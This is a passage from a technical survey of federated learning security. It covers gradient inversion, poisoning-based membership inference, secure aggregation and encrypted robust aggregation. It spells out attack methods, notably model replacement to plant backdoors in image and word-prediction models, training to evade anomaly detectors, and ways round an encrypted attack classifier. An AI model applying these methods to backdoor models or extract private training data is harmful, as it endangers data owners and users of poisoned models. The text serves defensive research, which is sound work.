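Clients with a dead model could notice that their gradient is zero and refuse to take part. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a subtler attack, in which the server alters the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. The server also alters everyone else's model so that the same two parameters receive no gradient. On a small image classifier, the attack detected with about 99% accuracy whether the target had trained on the image, for batches of up to 128. Two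 zeros among hundreds of thousands of entries are hard to notice, since normal gradients also contain many zeros.

In *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, each client mixes a hash of the model it received into the seed for its random masks, so the masks cancel only if all the clients received the same model. This remedy adds no communication, but a server can still send everyone the same malicious model. For example, it might choose one for which only one client contributes to some entries of the sum. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing an entry only if enough honest clients contributed to it. The server then has to learn which entries of each client's update are nonzero, and in a language model with a separate input embedding, those positions would show which tokens the client used.

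*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes models that malicious servers manipulate to get around large batches, several local steps and secure aggregation, and studies ways for clients to detect them. The attack in *No More Guessing* (2026) changes only the model's parameters and needs no sample of similar data, but it assumes that clients use the parameters they receive without checking them.

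### How serious is the threat in practice?

Several studies argue that the threat from gradient inversion has been exaggerated. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review with its own experiments, concluded that the attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". It found that attacks worked only early in training and that reconstruction became harder as clients took more local steps. Simple processing, such as rounding the gradient to fewer bits, was enough to stop the attacks without hurting the model's accuracy.

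Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reached an even stronger conclusion about images in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Even after strengthening the usual attack and giving it the correct labels, they judge reconstruction improbable for modern, well-optimised image models, including when the client trains on one image at a time. Their conclusion covers honest-but-curious servers without a generative model of similar pictures, and it doesn't extend to text.

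Newer attacks have weakened some of these arguments. Kalikman and colleagues report that TIGER performs well on rounded gradients, so rounding is no longer a dependable defence for text. Taking many local steps may not be enough either. A client that takes T steps sends

w_0 − w_T = η Σ_τ ∇L(w_τ), for τ = 0 to T − 1

and the server sees only the two endpoints, w_0 and w_T. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, fit a smooth curve between the endpoints, average the guessed images' gradient at seven points along it, and match that average to the update. The table gives the quality of their reconstructions of small colour photographs in decibels, where 6 more decibels mean roughly half the pixel error.

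| Attack | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, built for one step | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 26.5 | 23.2 |

Quality still fell as the steps increased, and the networks had only four layers, so this does not contradict Valadi and colleagues' findings on modern image models. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports that one attack on vision transformers that clients fine-tune through small added matrices even improved with more local steps.

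How much the server can learn from gradients also depends on how much of the model the clients train. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's work, clients trained only the last layer, about 1.3% of the parameters. When the server saw the average of five or ten clients' updates, its estimate of how many examples each class had was right 75% of the time, compared with 80% if it had assumed equal numbers.

A passive server probably can't recover photographs from a large modern network, but text from fine-tuned language models is at real risk. Organisations have to decide whether to hide gradients before they know which case they are in. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model weights each provider shared might expose patient information, and the project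 ended without an extension. The model used tables of patient data, which the image results don't cover.

### Privacy also needs protection against poisoning

Even if nobody can see the updates, a malicious participant can use poisoning to extract other people's data from the finished model. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies membership inference, where the attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if the data come from a medical trial.

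They illustrate the idea with a classifier that gives each input the majority label of its, say, three nearest training examples. The attacker adds two copies of the target, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly, and a third point very close by with the same wrong label. A single query on the target then reveals whether it was already in the training data. If it was, the three nearest examples are its three copies, and the right label wins by two to one. If it wasn't, the third neighbour is the nearby mislabelled point, and the wrong label wins.

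Neural networks are less predictable, but mislabelled examples can similarly make a model depend more on whether the target was in its training data. In CIFAR-10, adding 8 poisoned images raised the share of training-set targets that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of targets that weren't in the training data. In another test, an attacker trying to extract a secret six-digit number from a language model needed a median of 230 guesses with 64 poisoned sentences, down from 9,018 without them.

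Multiparty computation does not prevent such attacks, because each party still chooses its own data. When the attacker supplied half of the training set, as one of two companies training a model together might, the error rate of membership inference fell by a factor of eight across all the other party's examples. Detecting poisoned data is therefore part of protecting privacy, even for participants who don't care about the model's accuracy.

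The membership attack in *Truth Serum* requires the attacker to know the example being tested. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe an attack without that requirement, in which a malicious client sends poisoned updates to reconstruct other clients' images by gradient inversion. They consider this more realistic than a compromised server, since companies usually run servers in controlled environments while anyone may be able to join as a client. Neither robust aggregation at the server nor privacy protection at the clients reliably stopped the attack, and a badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15% compared with no defence.

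## What stops working when updates are hidden?

Secure aggregation makes gradient inversion harder, but it also hides the individual updates that the median, Krum and the other robust rules need. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) sets out a full protocol for phones in which the server can recover only the sum of the updates.

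### How masks hide everything except the sum

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, a mask. One of the two adds it to its value and the other subtracts it, so the mask disappears from the total. Suppose three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means that results wrap round to stay between 0 and 99. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 55, and clients 2 and 3 share 81. They send:

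client 1: 4 + 30 + 55 = 89

client 2: 7 − 30 + 81 = 58

client 3: 2 − 55 − 81 = −134, which wraps round to 66

The server adds 89, 58 and 66 to get 213, which wraps round to 13, the sum of 4, 7 and 2.

The server learns nothing except the sum. The values 10, 1 and 2 also sum to 13, and with the masks 30, 49 and 87 they would have produced the same three messages. For every set of values with the sum 13, exactly 100 combinations of masks produce 89, 58 and 66, so the messages give no evidence for one set over another. Bonawitz and colleagues state the general result in a lemma, which says that the masked values look uniformly random given the sum.

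Updates are long vectors, so exchanging a full-length mask with every other client would take too much communication. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties compute a shared secret from public messages. Both clients then expand the seed into the same mask with a pseudorandom generator.

Phones also lose their connections. If client 1 drops out after agreeing its masks, the server receives only 58 and 66, which add up to 24 modulo 100. The correct total is 9, because the remaining clients' updates are 7 and 2. The totals differ because client 1's masks, 30 and 55, no longer cancel. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others before sending its update. If a client drops out, the server collects shares from enough of the remaining clients to rebuild the key, recompute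 the missing masks and correct the total.

But client 1 may only have been slow. If its 89 arrives after the server has recovered the masks 30 and 55, the server can subtract them and read the 4. Each client therefore adds another mask that it shares with nobody, and distributes shares of that mask's seed. With a private mask of 12, client 1 would send 1 instead of 89, and a server that removed 30 and 55 would get 16. For each client, the others release shares of the key if it dropped out or shares of the private seed if it didn't, and honest clients never release both for the same client. A dishonest server might give clients different lists of who dropped out, so in the stronger version of the protocol the clients sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures.

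When clients drop out, the server has to rebuild masks, which takes much more computing. With 500 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server needed 2 seconds of computing if everyone stayed and 143 seconds if 30% left. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this rebuilding as a major obstacle to larger groups. A later protocol, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, makes each client's work grow far more slowly than the number of clients, but the server still learns only the sum of the updates.

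### Why the sum is not enough

The protocol does not check the clients' inputs. Suppose each value in the example should lie between 0 and 33, so that the sum of three values never exceeds 99. If client 2 enters 60 instead of 7, it sends 11 and the total becomes 66, which three honest clients with 22 each would also produce. The modulus must be roughly n times the largest legitimate value to hold the sum of n clients' values, so a malicious client can contribute as much as all the others together.

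Bonawitz and colleagues expected the operator to notice an obviously malformed total and repeat the round with other clients, but they acknowledged that a client that merely doubled its values would be hard to detect.

Processing the total more cleverly does not help. Take the two earlier sets of updates that have the same total:

A = (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −9), with sum −5 and median 1.0

B = (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1), with sum −5 and median −1.0

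No function can compute the median from the sum alone, because A and B both sum to −5 but have medians of 1.0 and −1.0. Krum can't be computed from the sum either, since it also picks 1.0 from A and −1.0 from B. The same is true of any other rule that stays close to the majority in both cases.

A server that guesses must be off by at least 1.0 in one of the two cases, and an attacker can make this error arbitrarily large. If the attacker sends −5,004 instead of −9, the sum is −5,000, the same as if all five clients had sent −1,000. Studying the masked messages doesn't help either because, by the lemma, they have the same distribution in A and B. Any procedure the server runs on them, even a random one, therefore produces each result with the same probability in both cases.

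This proof covers only a server that learns a single sum. A different protocol could still compute the median inside the encryption and reveal only the result. *FORTA* (2025) mentions designs that compute distances between hidden updates, identify the outliers and add up only the remaining updates. One of these is ByzSecAgg. *The Byzantine Threat Model*, a textbook chapter from the CommIT research group at TU Berlin, presents it as a way to filter updates without showing any of them to the server.

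Even a perfect protocol of this kind can reveal too much through its output. Krum outputs one client's entire update, so the server could try to reconstruct that client's training data from it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues raised this objection to using Krum where clients expect privacy.

### Seeing, computing and tracing

A server that cannot inspect individual updates can't detect an unusual one, efficiently compute the comparisons that would reveal it, or trace a bad result to the client that caused it. A protocol may restore one of these abilities without the others.

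Hiding updates prevents the server from inspecting them individually, and checking that it added them correctly would not replace that inspection. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) distinguishes adversaries who attack confidentiality, the integrity of the computation, or the model itself through well-formed but harmful updates. Secure aggregation addresses attacks on confidentiality, and verifiable versions can also prove that the sum is correct. Neither protection stops a poisoned update, because the sum that includes it is still correct.

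Some defences instead rely on information that clients report. Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have every client report its training loss, and the server gives less weight to clients whose losses jump or stop changing. In a test with five clients on handwritten digits, the final accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. But the attacker in that test was detectable because it manipulated the loss it reported, and a client that poisons its update can report an ordinary loss.

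In *Strengthening Privacy in Robust Federated Learning through Secure Aggregation*, Chu, İşler and Laoutaris faced the same difficulty with FedQV, a robust rule that weights clients by voting. Each client measures the cosine similarity between its new model and the last global model, and the server converts this similarity into a weight. The server cannot apply the weight to a masked update, because the masks cancel only in an unweighted sum. In the three-client example, doubling client 1's weight should give 2 × 4 + 7 + 2 = 17, but the server would get 2 × 89 + 58 + 66 = 302, which is 2 modulo 100.

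Chu and colleagues therefore send the weight back to the client, which multiplies its own model by it before adding the masks. This protected privacy in that a gradient inversion attack recovered half of a client's images without secure aggregation and none with it. But the design assumes that clients follow the protocol, and a malicious client could invent its score or ignore its weight. Chu and colleagues suggest making clients prove that they computed their scores honestly.

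Masking, encryption and secret sharing interfere with otherwise easy computations on updates in different ways. Sorting the masked values 89, 58 and 66 doesn't reveal the order of the real values 4, 7 and 2. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation (MPC) preserve the values, and both handle addition and multiplication well. But most robust rules also need to compare, sort or branch, and *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that researchers traditionally considered comparisons and selections impractical under homomorphic encryption alone.

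Branching is a problem because the computer must not reveal which way it went. A program working on plaintext can follow the instruction "if this update is too far from the others, skip it". On hidden data, skipping would show which update failed the test. The program has to compute a hidden bit c, equal to 1 for an update it keeps and 0 for one it rejects, and then calculate

Σ c_i g_i / Σ c_i

over all the clients, including those it has rejected. Cryptographers call such a program data-oblivious, because its sequence of steps does not depend on the data. A filter that discards half the updates early in a calculation normally saves work later on, but a data-oblivious one has to keep processing them.

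In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) needed to select the k highest scores from a list inside MPC. An ordinary program would keep a short list of the best scores and update it whenever a better one appeared, but it is hard to do this efficiently without revealing when the list changes. They found it faster to sort all the scores with a method designed for hidden data and take the first k. Cosine similarity also requires division and square roots, which took many more rounds of communication than multiplication.

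Under secure aggregation, the server can record which phones took part but not which of them sent a harmful update. It could exclude a suspect phone by treating it as a dropout and having the others help remove its masks, but it has no way to tell which phone to suspect. A phone can also stop the protocol by sending malformed messages that cause others to abort. Bonawitz and colleagues left the problem of identifying such phones to future work because identifying them often requires several extra rounds.

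Some ordinary security measures, such as access control, still work. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted and authorised users change the training data. An operator can check a participant's identity without reading anything it contributes, although this is easier with ten hospitals than with a million phones.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how much damage one unchecked client can do. They describe federated averaging with the formula

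G_new = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

where G is the current global model and L_i is the model that client i sends back. The sum runs over the clients selected for the round, n is the total number of clients, and η is a rate that the server sets. The attacker trains a model X that does the normal task well but also contains a backdoor. To make the new global model equal X, it submits

L_attacker = (n/η)(X − G) + G

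This assumes that the other clients' changes roughly cancel out, as they tend to do when training is nearly finished, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the others sent. In the experiments, n/η was 100. If a parameter was 2.00 in the global model and the attacker wanted it to be 2.03, it would submit 2.00 + 100 × 0.03 = 5.00. The server would divide the change of 3.00 by 100 and add the result to 2.00, which gives 2.03.

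An attacker can plant a backdoor that doesn't need a pixel pattern or a strange phrase as a trigger. One image classifier learned to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor learned to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single attacker in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without changing accuracy on the main task. Backdoors planted early in training faded quickly, but those planted near convergence tended to last for many rounds.

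Poisoning only the data was much less effective, because averaging diluted it. In the word-prediction task, with about 80,000 clients, an attacker needed to control 8 of them to make the backdoor work half the time, but 400 if it could corrupt only their data.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes the attack easier, because the server cannot detect the anomalous update or find out who sent it. They called detection "provably impossible" unless the aggregation protocol itself includes it, which is consistent with the proof above. They considered building detection into the protocol securely and efficiently a difficult open problem.

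They also argued that detection would fail even if the server could see everything. Their attacker trains its model on a combined loss,

L = α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano

where L_class measures errors on the normal task and the backdoor, L_ano measures how suspicious the model would look to the server's detector, and α sets the balance between them. Against a detector that looks only at the length of an update, the attacker can simply scale its update up to the permitted maximum. Non-IID data also prevent the server from setting its limits too tightly.

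Robust aggregation rules can be evaded and can reduce accuracy. Krum tends to choose an update near the current global model, so an attacker who controls a tiny fraction of the clients could craft an update to land there. Using the median reduced a word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. RandEigen, a newer rule from Lee and colleagues, reduces accuracy less, but *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that modern attacks still produce plausible-looking updates.

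A server that can measure updates can still make an attack harder. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a form of differentially private training that limits the length of every update and adds noise to the average. The attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round (50 out of 1,000), whereas one client in one round had been enough without these measures. With a length limit of 15, the backdoored updates for five of their ten trigger sentences exceeded the limit.

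Limits on update length that were strict enough to stop the attack altogether also greatly reduced the model's accuracy, so seeing the updates was far from a complete defence. Under plain secure aggregation, however, nobody enforces the limit, so the attacker can use the crude version of model replacement and send an update 100 times too long without having to disguise it.

### Cleaning data that nobody can read

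In outsourced or joint training, encryption hides the training examples. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) divides data sanitisation into identifying abnormal examples and removing them. Encryption mainly obstructs identification. A server can delete an encrypted example or give it a weight of zero without reading it, but it has to know which example is abnormal.

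The sphere defence rejects an example that is too far from the average of its class. A server can compute the averages and squared distances on encrypted examples, because they need mostly addition and multiplication. Comparing each distance with the threshold takes a lot of computation, and the result, a 0 or 1, is encrypted too. The server can multiply the example's contribution by this result, so that rejected examples have no effect on the model. But nobody can look through the rejected examples to see whether the threshold was sensible, and the server doesn't learn which owner supplied them.

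Other defences are even less practical under encryption. Reject On Negative Impact, which researchers have used to protect spam filters, measures how each email affects training and discards those that do a lot of harm. Doing this with encrypted emails would mean repeating at least part of the training for every message, and even a single encrypted training run is slow.

Defences that change the training procedure have the same problem. Cinà and colleagues note that these need access to both the training data and the model's parameters. In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) present a method for differentially private training on encrypted data that doesn't limit the length of each example's gradient, because doing so under encryption takes too much computation. This standard step would also restrain a poisoned example.

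The owner is the obvious person to clean the data, because they can read it before encrypting it. If a single company rents a cloud provider's computers, it can run any of the usual filters on its own machines and upload what passes. But the company may have turned to the cloud because it lacks the computers or the expertise, and methods such as activation clustering need a trained network. The provider could do some of the preparation on encrypted data instead. *Outsourced Privacy-Preserving Feature Selection Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a method in which an analyst selects useful features from encrypted data and only the owner can decrypt the result.

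When several owners train a model together, each can clean its own data. This protects against poison that an honest owner has collected by accident, for example from a public website, but a malicious owner will skip the cleaning. Honest owners also can't compare their examples with everyone else's, so if each of ten datasets contains a few poisoned records, each owner might mistake them for harmless oddities. Rose and colleagues call the usual sanitisation methods "not directly applicable due to privacy constraints" in joint training of this kind.

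Their own system, UTrace, restores some of the ability to trace. It starts when the finished model makes a suspicious mistake. Inside MPC, the servers compare the gradient of the misclassified input ẑ with the gradient of each training example z at several saved points in training:

I(z, ẑ) = Σ_t η_t cos(∇L(w_t; z), ∇L(w_t; ẑ))

where w_t is the model at point t, η_t is the learning rate and cos is the cosine similarity. A high score means that the example pushed the model towards the mistake. The servers average the k highest scores for each owner, because an average over a whole dataset would hide an owner who had poisoned only 0.1% of it. They reveal only the owners' scores, since scores for individual examples could show whether a particular record was in the training data.

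Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten data owners, of whom one to four were malicious, and found it effective against ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers. The owners' data had almost the same mix of classes, which is an easier case than hospitals that treat different diseases. UTrace also requires most owners to be honest, and it can begin only after someone reports a wrong prediction.

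## Can a server filter updates it cannot decrypt?

With homomorphic encryption (HE), a server can in principle run a robust rule on encrypted updates and return an encrypted result. Whether this is practical depends on the rule, because some operations take far more computation under encryption than others.

### Cheap and expensive operations

Many HE schemes pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, each in its own slot. Adding two ciphertexts adds all their slots at once and takes little computation. Multiplication also works on every slot at once, but it is slower, and only a limited number of multiplications can be done in a row. Ciphertexts contain small random errors that grow with each multiplication and eventually make the result impossible to decrypt. The length of the longest chain of multiplications in a calculation is called its multiplicative depth. For example, computing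 x⁸ by squaring three times has a depth of 3.

A server that runs out of depth can refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which runs an approximate version of decryption under encryption. This restores depth but takes much longer than a multiplication. Moving numbers between slots, for instance to sum a vector's entries, is also fairly slow.

These schemes have no built-in comparison or division, so the server has to imitate them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For whole numbers in a small range, the imitation can be exact. If the difference x between two values is always −1, 0 or 1, then

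x(x − 1) / 2

equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree. The difference between two 8-bit numbers can be anything from −255 to 255, which takes degree 510. For real numbers the result is only approximate, because a polynomial cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Values close to the threshold come out somewhere in between.

### Sorting encrypted updates

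A median needs many of these comparisons. Because the server can't use one result to choose the next comparison, it has to compare every pair. For n clients, that is n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per coordinate. The server then counts how many values are smaller than each client's value and uses the counts to select the middle one:

rank(i) = Σ_{j≠i} [g_j < g_i]

median = Σ_i [rank(i) = (n − 1)/2] · g_i

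A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The number of clients, n, is odd, and the clients' numbering breaks ties. For the earlier example's values of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −9, the ranks are 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0, so the formula multiplies the first client's 1.0 by 1 and the other values by 0. With 15 clients and a model of 431,080 parameters, the server needs about 45 million comparisons per round.

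Choffrut, Sirdey and colleagues (2023) built *SABLE*, which evaluates the coordinate-wise trimmed mean in this way, with the median as a special case. They chose rules that treat each coordinate separately because these suit packed ciphertexts. Krum selects a whole vector based on distances, which is harder to do efficiently under encryption. The team also ruled out TFHE, an HE scheme that handles comparisons well, because it works with a small range of numbers and does not pack them.

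SABLE makes the calculation practical by simplifying it. Clients cap their values and round them to 2, 3 or 4 bits. The server splits each number into digits and compares the digits, which keeps the degree of the polynomials low. For instance, three base-7 digits can represent any 8-bit number, and this reduces the degree needed for each comparison from 510 to 14. The server also leaves out the division at the end of the trimmed mean. In the five-client example with one suspected attacker, it would add the values ranked 1 to 3 to get 2.9, and the clients would decrypt this sum and divide it by 3.

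The table shows how many minutes one aggregation took. In the last column, the server used updates from only 2f + 1 randomly chosen clients, where f is the largest number of attackers it expects. At least f + 1 of the chosen clients are then honest.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clients | 1 core | 16 cores | 64 cores | 64 cores, sampled clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79,510 | 15 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.14 (7 clients) |
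| Fashion-MNIST | 431,080 | 15 | 145.1 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 0.79 (7 clients) |
| CIFAR-10 | 712,854 | 9 | 125.2 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0.65 (5 clients) |

Training on CIFAR-10 took 2,000 rounds, so at two minutes per round, aggregation alone would take nearly three days on 64 cores, or about 22 hours with sampling. The number of clients affects the time even more than the size of the model does, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. Going from 5 clients to 15 raised the time per coordinate from 3.2 to 30.8 milliseconds at 4-bit precision. Choffrut and colleagues designed SABLE for at most about 15 organisations, so it is not an option for thousands of phones.

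Despite the rounding, the models were about as accurate under four kinds of attack as those trained with an unencrypted trimmed mean at full precision. SABLE did better with flipped labels on CIFAR-10, perhaps because rounding brings honest updates closer together and gives attackers fewer values to choose from. However, the CIFAR-10 clients all had similar data, which makes attackers easier to spot.

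### Who can decrypt?

In SABLE, every client can decrypt the updates, but the server can't. If one client gave the server its key, the server could read every update from every round. Choffrut and colleagues assume that malicious clients may send harmful vectors but encrypt them correctly and never collude with the server. This assumption is a weak point in a system meant for untrustworthy clients, because an attacker willing to poison the model might also be willing to share a key.

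A threshold scheme reduces the danger by splitting the key so that decryption requires shares from at least t clients. Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, set t above the number of clients they expect to collude with the server. But a higher threshold makes decryption slower, because the participating clients must exchange partial results. Decrypting a single ciphertext takes about 1.3 seconds and 11 megabytes of traffic with 10 participating clients, and 127 seconds and about 1.2 gigabytes with 100. Each model in their experiments fills between 3 and 15 ciphertexts.

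Under both systems, the clients see the decrypted aggregate but the server does not. The clients therefore have to test the global model after each round, which the server could do under secure aggregation. A curious client can still attack the aggregate, for example with the text-recovery method of Shrikanth and colleagues.

### Scoring updates with a trained classifier

Bendoukha and colleagues avoid sorting. Their server checks each update separately, using a classifier trained in advance to recognise attacks. The idea comes from property inference, a privacy attack that infers general facts about a model's training data from its parameters. In this case, the classifier infers whether the client misbehaved.

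The server prepares the classifier before the real training begins:

1. It collects a dataset that resembles the clients' data, from public sources or a generative model.
2. It simulates 25 training runs of 50 epochs (passes through the data) each, with a different random start and mix of classes in every run.
3. At each epoch it computes one honest update and one malicious update from the same model, which gives 1,250 labelled examples of each kind.
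4. It looks for the layer of the network where the two kinds differ most clearly, and compresses that layer's values to 8 or 64 numbers.
5. It trains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, on the compressed values.

During the real training, the clients encrypt their models with CKKS, an HE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. For each client i, the server calculates

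z_i = A d_i

P_i ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−k · s(z_i)))

where d_i is the difference between the client's model and the global model in the chosen layer, A is the matrix that compresses it, s is the SVM's score, and k controls how sharply the weight P_i changes from 0 to 1. The first step needs only multiplication and addition, as does s for the simple SVMs used here. The second is a sigmoid, a smooth step, which the server replaces with a polynomial of degree 32 and depth 8. The new global model is the weighted average

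w_new = Σ n_i P_i w_i / Σ n_i P_i

where w_i is client i's model and n_i is the number of examples it holds. In the five-client example, if the honest clients got a weight of 0.95 and the attacker 0.02, the average would be 0.95, close to the honest mean of 1.0. The weights stay encrypted, so the server doesn't find out whom it has filtered, and the same attacker can return in every round.

The server doesn't need most clients to be honest, because it doesn't compare them with each other. The main experiments used ten clients, five of them malicious, over 50 rounds. The classifiers' F1 scores, which balance missed attackers against false alarms, ranged from 89.2%, for shuffled labels, to about 94%.

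In the backdoor test, the attackers added a small square to photographs of traffic signs and labelled them "End of speed limit". Without the filter, the backdoor worked almost every time and accuracy on ordinary signs fell by about 15%. The filter kept the backdoor's success below 25%, which may still be unacceptable in a car, and brought accuracy to within about 5% of its level in training without attackers. This gap was larger for shuffled labels, at about 10%.

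In another test, six of ten clients were malicious and used two different attacks. A single classifier trained on both attacks brought accuracy back towards its level without attackers.

Bendoukha and colleagues timed the encrypted calculations on a laptop processor. The times below are in seconds. The filter time for flipped labels includes 3.6 seconds for division, which the other columns exclude.

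| Step | Backdoor | Reversed gradients | Flipped labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the layer | 4.1 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 4.0 |
| SVM score | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Sigmoid | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Whole filter | 6.8 | 6.4 | 24.4 | 7.1 |
| Filter and aggregation | 8.3 | 8.4 | 26.1 | 9.0 |
| Bootstrapping (separate) | 22.9 | 24.1 | 32.7 | 25.0 |

The totals appear to cover one run of the filter, so scoring ten clients one after another would take roughly ten times as long. The time still grows only in proportion to the number of clients, whereas in SABLE it grows with the square of that number.

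Bootstrapping takes longer than everything else combined. The server does it once a round to refresh its encrypted copy of the global model for the next comparison, and can do it while the clients decrypt and train. With 50 clients, decrypting a single ciphertext and training for two epochs takes about 37 seconds, which is long enough for the server to finish bootstrapping. With 10 clients, decryption is much faster, so the clients may have to wait for the server.

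### How an attacker might get past the classifier

A trained classifier may not recognise an attack that differs from the simulated ones. The simulated backdoors varied in size, position and target label, so the real trigger did not exactly match them, but it was still a small patch of pixels. Bendoukha and colleagues did not test backdoors without a patch, such as the green cars used by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, or attackers who adapt to the filter. An attacker who could guess which layer the server examines might send honest values for that layer and poison the others.

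A very large update could distort the average even with a small weight. If the attacker in the five-client example sent −900 instead of −9 and still got a weight of 0.02, the average would be about −3.7. The polynomial also approximates the sigmoid only within a limited range. Far outside that range, a polynomial of degree 32 grows extremely fast, so an update with an extreme score could receive an enormous weight instead of a tiny one. The convergence proof avoids this by assuming a limit on the length of malicious updates. The server could enforce that limit by clipping updates, but clipping them under encryption requires more comparisons or divisions, which the timings do not include.

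The division in the weighted average has a flaw as well. Let S be the average weight, Σ n_i P_i / Σ n_i. To approximate 1/S, the server starts with x = 4 − 4S and twice replaces x with

x(2 − Sx)

Working through the algebra shows that the result is too small by a fraction (1 − 2S)⁸. There is no error when S is 0.5, as it would be with half the clients malicious and a perfect filter, but the result is 17% too small when S is 0.9 and zero when S is 1. In a round with no attackers, the formula would therefore shrink the global model or even wipe it out. An easy fix should be to start with x = 1, which would give an error of (1 − S)⁴. That is zero when nobody is malicious and 6% when half the clients are.

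The method also needs suitable data for the simulations. For the income-prediction task, the server used data from California while the clients had data from ten other states, which is a reasonable test of imperfectly matched data. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the server drew 10,000 images from the same datasets the clients used. A real server might not have such similar data, especially if the clients' data are medical records.

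Finally, the networks were small. With the settings used for most of these tests, a ciphertext holds 8,192 numbers, so a billion-parameter model would fill about 122,000 ciphertexts. The filter itself needs fairly little computation because it scores only one layer, but the server still has to multiply every ciphertext by the client's weight, and the clients have to decrypt the whole result.

### How ShieldFL leaked gradients

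Another way to avoid sorting is to weight updates by their similarity to a reference, which can be measured with a dot product and so needs only multiplication and addition. PEAR, which Bhaskar and colleagues describe briefly, does this with CKKS. ShieldFL, an earlier scheme, used Paillier encryption, which supports addition but cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. It therefore split the decryption key between two servers and relied on them not to collude.

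ShieldFL finds the update least similar to the previous round's aggregate and uses it as the reference for what a poisoned gradient looks like. The more another update resembles this reference, the less weight it gets. To compute a similarity, the first server adds a random mask to both vectors and helps the second server decrypt the masked versions. The second server multiplies them and returns the encrypted result, and the first removes the effect of the mask.

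Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, noticed that the first server adds the same mask to both vectors. If client i's gradient is g_i, the previous aggregate is a and the mask is r_i, the second server sees g_i + r_i and a + r_i. It can simply subtract one from the other:

(g_i + r_i) − (a + r_i) = g_i − a

Suppose the aggregate a is 5, and two clients have gradients of 4 and 7 and masks of 30 and 12. The second server sees 34 and 35 for the first client and 19 and 17 for the second, so it learns that the gradients are 1 below and 2 above the aggregate. Every client downloads the aggregate. If just one tells the second server that a is 5, the server can recover everyone's gradient without breaking the encryption or colluding with the first server.

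The obvious remedy is to mask the two vectors separately. Wu and colleagues reject this because the masked vectors would then have the wrong similarity. That is true, but the first server should be able to correct it. If it masks g with r and a with s, then

(g + r)(a + s) = ga + gs + ar + rs

It knows r and s and holds encrypted copies of g and a, so it can compute the last three terms under encryption and subtract them from the result. With g = 4, a = 5, r = 30 and s = 12, the second server would return 34 × 17 = 578. Subtracting 48, 150 and 360 leaves 20, the correct product.

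Wu and colleagues instead use CKKS, which can multiply encrypted numbers. The first server multiplies the two vectors before adding a fresh mask, so the second server sees only masked products. This also cuts the exchanges between the servers from four rounds to two. The first server still learns the similarities, and a malicious server could falsify the result. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier findings of leaks in two similar two-server schemes, PEFL and LSFL, so the steps around the encryption need as much scrutiny as the encryption.

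### Training wholly under encryption

So far the clients have computed their own gradients on unencrypted data. If they encrypt the training examples instead, the server has to compute the gradients under encryption too. It has to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials, and because each step builds on the weights from the last one, it has to keep refreshing the encrypted weights.

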